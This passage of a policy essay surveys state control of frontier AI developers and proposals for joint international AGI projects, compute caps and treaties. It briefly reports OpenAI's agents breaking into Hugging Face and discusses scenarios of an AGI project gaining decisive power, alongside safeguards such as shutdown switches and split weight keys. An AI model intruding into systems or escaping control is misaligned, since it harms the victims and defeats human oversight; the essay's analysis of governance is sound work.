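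So Anthropic kept the right to set the terms on which it sells Claude, and the Pentagon could still buy elsewhere. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Using it would have tested whether the state can take away a developer's control over how people use its model. He had little need to use it, because a competitor was willing to supply the Pentagon. If the government had merged all the developers into one project, or if only one company could make such models, it would have had no competitor to turn to and might have been much readier to use compulsion.

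The government still needed Anthropic. In April, while government lawyers were defending the designation, the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin cited this as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

### Early access and the Fable 5 restriction

The voluntary early-access scheme of June 2026 comes from an executive order that the White House withdrew in late May and then changed slightly. Officials can run classified tests on a model in the 30 days before its release and must keep what they learn confidential. The company still decides whether and when to release the model, and the Cairo Review describes the arrangement as giving the state access without formal control.

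Thirty days of access can still give the government influence over a release. Suppose officials find in the third week that a model helps hackers more than its developer realised. The order gives them no power to stop the release, but they can ask for a delay, and a company that needs government contracts or support for new power supplies will probably agree. Because so much depends on informal pressure, supporters of mandatory testing consider the order too weak and opponents of regulation distrust it.

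The government went further when it had Anthropic restrict Fable 5, which the company had already judged ready for release. Officials gave no public evidence or details of the weakness that worried them. The Cairo Review suggests that several agencies were involved, probably including the NSA and the Commerce Department.

While the restriction lasted, the state effectively held the right to decide on release. This is the best evidence so far for soft nationalisation, because officials overrode a decision the owner had already made. However, it doesn't fit the idea that governments move steadily from mild controls to strong ones. The United States had dropped compulsory reporting under Trump and then intervened directly at the point of release, without first creating a legal procedure for doing so.

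The government has good reason to act quickly in such an emergency. If people really could turn Fable 5 into a hacking tool, they could have kept using it throughout a month of court hearings. But secrecy prevented outsiders from judging whether the danger was real. The restriction may also have made downloadable Chinese models more attractive to foreign customers. A foreign bank that builds its software on Claude now knows that Washington can interrupt the service without explanation, whereas nobody can withdraw a Chinese model whose weights the bank has already downloaded.

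### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It is much closer to a coordinating body than to the project Aschenbrenner predicted. Clayton's appointment suggests that the White House now sees frontier AI largely as a security matter, whereas the bills in Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department.

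The force's deadline for developers to hire external safety auditors gives the government a way to influence them through testing, though the companies still decide what to train and release. Congress has not passed a law requiring such audits, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that missed the deadline. The main consequence would probably be the loss of the administration's goodwill, which matters to companies that have seen how the government treated Anthropic.

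By December 2026 the gradual forecast had done better than the forecast of a single project. The developers had not merged, and the government owned none of them. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since he predicted a project by 2027 or 2028. But he expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical systems by itself, to help persuade Washington. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, officials responded with investigations and a lawsuit, not a plan to take over OpenAI. An attack that cut off electricity or killed people might produce a very different reaction. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" as a response to superintelligence.

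### How China steers its companies

The Chinese government can already steer its AI companies through licensing and other means, so it has little need to take them over, which many people in Washington assume it could do overnight. A Chinese company must generally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. Officials can therefore delay or prevent a release through an ordinary procedure, without the kind of improvisation that surrounded Fable 5.

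The Chinese government also influences who gets computing power. American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, so developers have good reason to please anyone who can offer them capacity. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that oversees China's largest state-owned companies has pushed them to build more computing centres and to support AI projects in industry. The country's latest five-year plan provides for the state to buy computing services and to monitor and allocate capacity nationally. The state can thus own much of the computing infrastructure while the companies that train models on it remain private.

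Procurement gives the developers a further reason to follow official priorities. Government bodies and state-owned companies are huge potential customers, and they can require a model to meet particular standards before they buy it. A developer might then work on factory robots instead of a consumer product because the state has created a more profitable market for them, though the company still formally decides what to train.

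Seizing these companies outright could damage what the government wants from them. They compete for young engineers, who expect high pay and freedom to experiment, and they learn a lot from open research and foreign users. If the state bought a leading developer and made its researchers report to a ministry, many might leave for a rival or go abroad. The developer could then fall behind even with all the chips it needed. Chinese policymakers seem somewhat aware of this, since their policy documents promise better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private business. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy.

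Too much steering can do similar harm. A company that spends much of its time on registrations, official meetings and state projects has less time for research. The Cairo Review regards this gradual loss of initiative as China's main risk, whereas the United States is more likely to leave its companies alone until a crisis and then intervene in a hurry.

Beijing might still seize a company if it became strategically indispensable and refused to cooperate, or if war broke out over Taiwan. It might also do so if American developers crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Even then, it would probably begin with stricter licences, compulsory access for officials and direct instructions to managers, which would give it almost all the rights of an owner except the right to the profits.

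There is no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in China's arms industry, though American analysts often describe them as effectively nationalised. Anthropic, by contrast, has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. Chinese analysts cite this and the Pentagon dispute as proof that the US government won't let a company's principles limit what the state does with AI. Each government can use the other's growing control over AI companies as a reason to increase its own.

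## The case for a joint international project

A national AI project in the United States or China could worsen their rivalry if each government tightens its control over AI in response to the other. Supporters of a joint international project want several governments to develop the most capable AI together, so that none of them owns it alone. They disagree about how many governments to include and how much say each should have.

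### Why no single state should own it

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar give the most far-reaching reason in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. The board of the project that builds an AGI is the obvious candidate to decide which goals and rules it will follow. If the AGI then took over AI research and quickly produced superintelligence, the board might gain a lead that no other country could overcome. It could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other armies without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a similar system. The project would then be a world government in practice, run under rules that its founders wrote for a research programme.

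MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government can watch it and take it over. No higher authority can do this to a state-run project. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but those are dangerous ways to restrain a government. Even a democracy might become authoritarian while it held so much power. If several governments shared control and one became authoritarian, the others could resist. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that this scenario is plausible enough to count in favour of joint control.

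They would not give every country a vote, partly because the United States would refuse. They also argue that most of the gain comes from moving away from a single ruler. Going from one person in charge to a coalition representing 100 million people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is an increase of about one. Counting this way makes leaving out most of humanity look like a detail. The nine founding countries that MacAskill proposes for a joint project have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population, compared with 4% for the United States alone.

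Other arguments for sharing control do not depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, argues from fairness. He reasons that because advanced AI exposes everyone to risk, everyone deserves a share of the benefits, and its developers should answer to all of humanity. The usual complaint about companies then applies to governments too, since a national project answers only to its own citizens.

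Belfield is more concerned with war. A rival that could not win a race against an American project would have to accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten cyberattacks, blockades or strikes on data centres. He argues that a rival would have less reason to fear a joint project, because one leader could hardly prepare a surprise attack while allied governments and companies were watching. That holds only if the allies can see what is going on. China might also find an alliance of its rivals more threatening than the United States alone.

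### The designs side by side

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one laboratory for the whole world. A European blueprint and a wider plan by Brundage both borrow the name of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Belfield prefers an American project with allied partners. MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

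| Design | Members | Votes | Money | Who does the work | May others compete? | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states | Collective, under a treaty | Member states | Scientists in one secure laboratory | No | All signatories |
| CERN for AI, European blueprint | EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Partly weighted by investment | The EU, governments and companies | Outside researchers and in-house teams | Yes | Members, and everyone where models are safe to publish |
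| CERN for AI, Brundage's version | The US and allies first, eventually all countries | Left open | Companies and governments pool resources | Existing companies and scientists together | Yes, at least at first | Everyone |
| Allied partnership | The US and democratic allies | The US decides after consulting | Governments and companies | Private contractors | Yes, but with older chips | Members, the US first |
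| Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight other founders; others may invest | By shareholding, with 52% for the US | Shareholders | AI companies under contract | Not at the frontier, unless the project approves | Shareholders, and countries that keep to the limits |

### One laboratory for the world

MAGIC is the strictest of these designs. Its members would forbid anyone outside the laboratory to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations. That limit is low today, since even Switzerland's Apertus used roughly six times as many. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it further over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

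Governments would enforce the ban through cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs. Each government would order the companies on its territory to refuse larger runs, and governments would check on one another. They would also keep a register of advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

The laboratory would look for safer designs rather than make existing ones bigger. It would first try to build models that were as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best system in 2023, and that researchers could prove safe. It would move on to more powerful models only after it had succeeded, and if no proof emerged, it would stop and wait. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools similar to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Every member could have the resulting discoveries, because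 sharing information with one more country costs almost nothing. If general-purpose systems followed, the members would also have to divide the profits.

The scientists would work in separate groups on computers not connected to the internet. They would undergo strict background checks and face prison for leaking secrets, and they could not do similar work after leaving. The proposal suggests Singapore as a possible site because it is stable and on good terms with both the United States and China.

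Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several independent teams would probably make faster progress on safety, so they allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. They also accept that a wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, and propose that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. But a country that joined only the ban would give up its own frontier AI and have to take other members' word for what the project was doing. It would need a strong voice in the project's governance for that bargain to be worthwhile, since it could not leave and start a rival.

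The proposal sets aside whether governments would accept the ban. It has also become harder to carry out since 2023, because anyone can now download Apertus and many stronger models, and governments cannot recall those copies by treaty.

### CERN and its imitators

CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. It smashes subatomic particles together in machines that no university, and few countries, could afford alone. Each member state has one vote in its governing council and contributes according to its national income. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. CERN has built progressively larger machines, so its members could judge each one before paying for the next.

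Belfield thinks the comparison between CERN and AI fails because AI has military uses. Rival countries can share a particle accelerator because its results give none of them a weapon, but a frontier model could help any of them break into the others' networks. CERN has also never needed to prevent others from doing physics research.

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to Europe in *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They want Europe to develop general-purpose AI that people can trust and to depend less on foreign suppliers. The founders would be the EU countries, their neighbours in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could become partial members, with no vote and no access to sensitive research.

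A board of national representatives would appoint the director and approve major decisions on building and releasing models, but would not take part in daily management. Countries that invested more might have more votes, and major decisions would require a weighted supermajority. Companies could advise the board but not vote. Two boards of independent experts would check the laboratory's work. One would assess whether it served its mission, and the other would review safety and release.

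Some programmes would pay universities and companies across Europe to pursue risky ideas, following the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. In-house teams would handle sensitive work and large models. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory publish the weights of models that pose little danger. As models grew more dangerous, it would first license the weights to vetted companies and later keep them private, letting customers use the models only over the internet.

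The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is at most about €12 billion a year, or around 3% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. The blueprint cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had just produced a strong model with modest resources, as evidence that the richest developer need not win. DeepSeek's success is a fair reason to expect useful research from a European laboratory, but weaker evidence that the laboratory could catch up with the leaders, since the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

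The Centre for Future Generations recommends setting up its proposed project as a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for research partnerships between public and private organisations. Article 187 of one of the EU's two main treaties lets the EU create such bodies. A Joint Undertaking can accept money from all the intended sources, set its own salaries, sell products and share profits among its members. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed, whereas a new treaty organisation like CERN would take years to set up. The drawback for Britain, Switzerland and Canada is that they would be joining a body whose legal basis they had no part in writing.

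Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a CERN-like institution for AI in 2024. Belfield cites a report from that year that the Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. The EU has concentrated on providing computers. Its "AI Factories" give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers, but each can spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of the leading chips of early 2025. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which von der Leyen compared to CERN. That November it also launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot that pools computing power, data and funding for scientists who use AI. These programmes provide resources for other people's projects, whereas the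 blueprint's laboratory would train large models itself, under the control of its member governments.

Brundage has something much larger in mind. His "CERN for AI" would eventually become the world's leading developer, and he hopes every country would join. The work would proceed in four overlapping steps:

1. Companies and governments design secure chips and data centres together, so that nobody can steal what they build later.
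2. They pool their safety research and agree on the conditions for building more capable systems.
3. They combine computing power, staff and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They share the results, for example by solving scientific problems and giving people everywhere access to somewhat weaker versions.

The United States would lead at first, joined by its closest intelligence partners and by countries important to chipmaking, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The EU would have some form of partnership, and Brundage thinks the group would have to address the question of China before long.

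Companies could limit their risk by joining in stages. One might commit 1% of its computing power, a competitor would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Participants could also sign promises that take effect only once enough others have signed.

Brundage wants to separate the question of where AI is built from that of who controls it. One organisation could run the computers while a much wider public helped to set the rules for the AI's behaviour and decide how much risk to accept. Riskier decisions would need agreement from more people. The organisation might choose some decision-makers by lottery, so that they had no company or country to favour. But he leaves open the exact voting rules, the division of profits and the role of military work, which companies and governments would probably fight over hardest.

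### An American project with allies

Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter aircraft programme. The United States leads it, one American company is the main contractor, and allies join in three tiers. An ally's tier reflects its financial contribution and determines how much technology it receives, which subcontracts its companies can bid for and how soon it gets the aircraft. An AI version might include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries.

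Belfield doubts that the United States would agree to give its allies formal votes. If every member had to consent, the project could stall, and under majority voting the allies could outvote the United States. He therefore expects the American government to make the final decisions after informing or consulting its partners. They could object, or leave and take their money and expertise with them.

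The partnership would start with a pilot. Governments and companies would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a data centre in the United States under American security, and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would build a bigger data centre and train a bigger model. They would decide whether to continue every year or two, so nobody would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the outset.

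Private companies could still train any model they liked, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. The partnership would resell its old chips when it moved on to the next generation. This is less restrictive than MAGIC's ban, but the effect might be similar for a company that wanted to build the world's best model.

Users in member countries could reach the finished model over the internet. Or the project could send the weights to licensed companies in each country, which would adapt and sell the model under supervision. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to monitored power stations. The project would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, but it might share edited safety results to reassure China.

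The allies would have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every manufacturer of advanced chips needs, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Britain and Canada have many skilled researchers. In theory, these countries could build a rival project without the United States. Belfield regards this as a poor second choice, useful mainly as a threat, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American protection against China.

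Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the one on misuse seems the most doubtful, because allies can restrain the United States by threatening to leave, but only while it still needs their chips, money or staff. After training, the weights would be in an American data centre with American guards, and an ally that left would lose its access while the project kept the model. Britain was in a similar position in 1946, when Congress ended cooperation on atomic energy.

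### How Intelsat worked

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar describe a more formal way to share control. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The Kennedy administration wanted a worldwide network that would impress developing countries and bring them American rather than Soviet broadcasts.

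The likely alternative was a network owned by AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States. AT&T planned to use satellites that moved across the sky, which needed expensive ground stations, and it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground equipment. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company in which telephone companies and the public each held half the shares. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

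In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own a communications satellite network. COMSAT managed it and hired other companies to build the satellites. Member countries invested money and paid for the capacity they used. In return they received a share of the earnings and free access to the technical information.

Each country's votes reflected its expected use of the network, which the founders estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Calls within a country counted if they covered more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American share. Each founder's share fell as new members joined, but the agreement guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%.

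The United States could block any decision, but on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed support from members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not prevent them if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

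Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The founders had agreed to renegotiate their interim terms, and the new terms took effect in 1973. The American share could no longer exceed 40%, however much the country used the network, and COMSAT, the American company that managed the network, had to hand over management by 1979. A new assembly gave every country one vote, although another body still weighted votes by use.

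Competition then weakened Intelsat. Countries and regions launched their own satellites in the 1970s and 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to use satellites to win friends. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

The United States gave up its majority nine years after the founding, as it had expected to. By then it had got most of what it wanted, including its preferred type of satellite. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that it might accept a similar exchange for AGI, with a lot of control at first and less later. But if the first AGI project could become a world government, the early decisions would matter far more than the later ones. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would also have less reason to give up votes if AI made it more dominant every year.

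AI also differs from satellites in ways that affect the bargaining. Satellites were mainly commercial, and armed forces built separate systems for classified uses, whereas the same AI model may serve a bank and an air force. In the 1960s governments did much of the research and the American government controlled every rocket that could launch an American satellite, while today private companies own almost all the AI chips. But the United States could have built its satellites without foreign technology, and it can't make the best AI chips without Taiwan and the Netherlands. That gives its allies a better chance of real influence than they had in 1964.

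### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill turned this history into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The main idea is to give other countries real influence over a few important decisions and let the United States make the rest (Forethought, *The International AGI Project Series*, 2026). That should make the project quicker to act and easier for Washington to accept.

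The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip industry. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China might still join later. Other countries could buy shares, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

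The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI closer. MacAskill accepts that, despite the dangers of AGI, because a project with a long lead could pause at the most dangerous moments without being overtaken. To protect that lead, members would agree not to train models above a compute threshold outside the project without its approval.

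Shareholders would receive profits in proportion to their investment. Countries that kept to the limits and did not attack members would together receive 10% of the shares, without having to join. The project would divide half of that 10% equally among countries and the other half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% of the shares, though it has 18% of the world's people. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI and its products.

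MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key among the nine founders using Shamir's secret sharing, so that any six could rebuild the key but five would learn nothing about it. This protects a stored model better than one in use, because a data centre that runs the model has to hold a readable copy. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not tolerate the shutdown switches. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

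### Counting the votes

Votes in MacAskill's organisation would be proportional to shares. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Of the remaining 33%, countries that kept to the limits would receive 10%, and countries and companies could buy the other 23% in stages. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone.

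Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AGI, what values and rules it must follow, when to release it and whether to amend the treaty. The United States and the other eight founders together have 67%, which is just enough. If the eight had equal shares, each would hold a little under 1.9%, so losing one founder's support would leave 65.1% and the United States would need votes from other countries.

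But companies cannot vote. If they bought all of the 23% on sale, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of those 77, or 67.5%. It could then make major decisions even if every other country objected.

The same thing would happen at the founding if unsold shares do not count. The United States would lose this power once other countries, such as France or India, had bought more than 1% of the shares, because its 52% is exactly two thirds of 78%. This assumes that the 10% set aside for well-behaved countries carries votes, which it may not, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. Without those votes, the United States would start with 52/67, or 77.6%, and would keep its two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than 11%.

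MacAskill's main proposal includes another rule that would prevent this. Major decisions also need the consent of two thirds of the founding countries, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four could block it, however small their shareholdings. But the draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes by shareholding. Under the draft, a United States with 67.5% of those votes could choose the AGI's values by itself and then amend the treaty to make its control permanent. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, and adding one sentence would fix this one. The allies would need to insist on it before signing, because afterwards they might not have the votes to add it.

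### MacAskill's later doubts

MacAskill only tentatively considered a joint project the best realistic option. He worried that it would be slow and make poor decisions, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He does not expect to finish the plan, but he published it so that governments would have a starting point if a shock suddenly made them want such a project.

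He has since become more doubtful, and gives two reasons in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would produce only a fairly modest acceleration. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of making AI act as people intend, presumably because customers do not want to buy AI that disobeys them.

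The first of these doubts weakens the world-government argument for sharing control, because a project that never gains an overwhelming lead cannot rule everyone else. The same doubt makes an exclusive project harder to justify, since the members would be giving up competition to guard against a smaller danger. Brundage's fairness argument still holds, because people outside the United States would bear some of the risk from American AI. But they could also gain a say through something less ambitious than a jointly owned laboratory, such as an agreement on what any developer may build.

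## The case for international limits without a joint developer

Some people think governments should set up an international regime to limit AI development before debating who should do it. In their view, a joint project could come later or not at all.

### Red lines before laboratories

Critics of the joint-project plans regard a "CERN for AI" as a distraction. Governments might pay for a new public laboratory, but it would start well behind the leading companies and give them no reason to slow down. Pausing all the leading developers and merging them into one project would do far more for safety, but their chief executives would have to give up their companies. These critics want states to agree first on red lines, things that no developer may build or let its AI do. An inspection body would follow, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear facilities.

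The argument assumes that a catastrophe could be only months or a few years away. If the danger is more distant, governments have time to both build a laboratory and negotiate limits. The argument also assumes that the world lacks enforcement and political will, not research capacity. If the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, red lines would only buy time, and a public laboratory could help to use that time well. The second assumption is more doubtful, because many supporters of limits want them so that safety research can catch up.

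Supporters also claim that states usually agree on rules first and create the institution afterwards. In the nuclear case the institution came first, since the IAEA dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from 1968. To protect the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1985 to cooperate on research and added binding limits in 1987.

Red lines have a lot of public support. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. They urged governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but none was close in early December. At a 2026 summit in India, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a body like the IAEA. According to Lawfare, Hassabis has also supported a CERN for AI, so the two ideas can be compatible.

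### Aguirre's closed gates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that nobody, public or private, should build superintelligence until people know how to control it and humanity as a whole has decided to go ahead. He thinks a person could not direct such a system, and compares the idea to a fern running General Motors.

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous and a chess program plays better than any human, but each does only one job. He uses "Tool AI" to mean AI that lacks at least one of these properties, or has it only to a limited degree, and expects it to provide most of what people want from the technology.

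Aguirre would cap both the computation behind an AI's output, at 10²⁷ operations in total, and the speed at which the AI runs, at 10²⁰ operations per second. The speed limit corresponds very roughly to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips could enforce the caps by working only with regularly renewed permission. Aguirre accepts that caps this high would probably not prevent AGI, so he relies on licensing and strict liability to do that. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Strict liability would hardly deter a secret military laboratory, though it might well deter a company whose executives risked ruin.

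Aguirre opposes an American Manhattan Project for AGI. He doubts it would speed up development much, since companies are already spending as much as they can, and expects it mainly to inspire a Chinese project, alarm Russia and make an agreement on limits much harder to reach. Instead, he suggests an "Apollo project" in which the government would develop secure chips, software with mathematically proven safety properties, and AI tools for science. He also favours public and nonprofit AI developers, and suggests that a public fund could hold shares in AI companies.

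Aguirre's plan would still give governments a great deal of power. He concedes that controls on computing within a country would look "a lot like a nationalization of computation", but considers this much safer than a merger between AI companies and the state. He would also endorse a plan for a single international developer, but expects it to need even more political will than his own plan would.

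### MIRI's draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, later drafted its own, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

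The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, initially with no other members. Each could veto any decision. A technical body would run the system from day to day and could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. The starting limits on training are:

- Up to 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
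- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal unless the technical body grants an exception, for instance for medical AI or self-driving cars.
- Developers may go on using older models, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

The plan for MAGIC, the exclusive world laboratory, sets a similar ceiling for outsiders but lets the laboratory exceed it. MIRI's draft does not set up such a laboratory.

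Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A forbidden training run on a cluster small enough to stay undeclared would therefore be very slow.

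Limits on computing would not be enough for long, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 20 times the proposed ceiling. At that rate, a developer could legally match GPT-4 in under three years. After four years, a fifth of one H100 chip could do the work that needed 16 at the start, and some home computers are that powerful. A single invention can also produce roughly two years' progress at once, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did.

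The draft therefore also restricts research. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work on more capable general AI or more efficient AI chips. This is probably the hardest part of the treaty for a free society to accept. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the halt last. They point to the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether that law violates the right to free speech.

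Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). They could also use these measures against countries that never joined. But the council decides by consensus, so it could confirm a violation by the United States or China only if the accused country agreed. The two countries would each have to rely on their own intelligence services and ability to retaliate.

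Companies could remain private under the treaty, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might bring chips into monitored facilities by using its power to take private property with compensation. A treaty without a joint developer could therefore still lead to partial nationalisation of computing.

MIRI admits that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. It suggests that the United States and China begin by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They could then warn each other of major training runs and test ways of checking compliance before agreeing on binding limits.

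In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared a halt with a national project that would try to give the United States control of AI worldwide. They rated the national project as low-risk for misuse by malicious groups, but high-risk for loss of control, war and a lasting bad political order. They rated the halt as medium-risk for a lasting bad political order and low-risk for the other three. These ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and the comparison leaves out a joint international project. They also list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

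### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

Haydn Belfield, who also supports an American-led allied project, proposes a much less restrictive regime. His International AI Agency would promote frontier AI and make it safer. It would write safety standards, check that developers followed them, and help poorer countries get access to the technology. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to cooperate. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large numbers of the newest AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

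Suppose the United Arab Emirates wanted to buy 50,000 of these chips. The agency would check whether the country required developers to assess the risks of large training runs and protect their models from theft. If so, chip-exporting countries could approve the sale. If the UAE later shut out the agency's monitors, the exporters would stop further sales. The chips it already had would keep working but fall behind newer ones within a few years.

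Belfield takes this division of labour from nuclear policy. The IAEA inspects, and the NPT forbids its members to export nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. Countries that want these imports therefore have a reason to let inspectors in, and the inspections give exporters evidence. The bargain might be easier to organise for AI, because many of the steps in making advanced chips can each be performed by only one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. Those countries would also want to prevent "compute havens", whose lax rules would attract developers much as tax havens attract money.

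Belfield acknowledges that countries without the chips might see the agreement as unfair, a complaint they already make about the NPT. The agreement would also encourage smuggling and attempts to make chips independently. He expects the agency to begin without China, because of mutual hostility and the risk of espionage. It could then prevent allies from undercutting one another, but would do little to slow a race between the United States and China. MIRI's plan starts with those two countries, so it would do more to slow that race but be much harder to negotiate.

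### A joint project as the way out

MIRI does not intend the limits to be permanent. Scher and colleagues write that the conditions for lifting them "may include" a long record of solving safety problems, broad agreement among experts, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. A joint project could therefore still be set up later, as a step towards lifting the limits.

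In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed, including the NPT and the Paris climate agreement, named specific achievements that would end the treaty entirely. He then graded several possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI. In the table, accuracy means how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, and sovereignty means how much freedom it leaves to governments.

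| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Society and safety research are better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Few or no AI accidents have happened | Medium | High | Medium | Low |

Finke makes a joint project the condition mainly because it could end racing. A single project could choose its own balance between progress and safety, especially if the limits still applied to everyone else. It might also be more democratic, and member states could keep restricting what it did.

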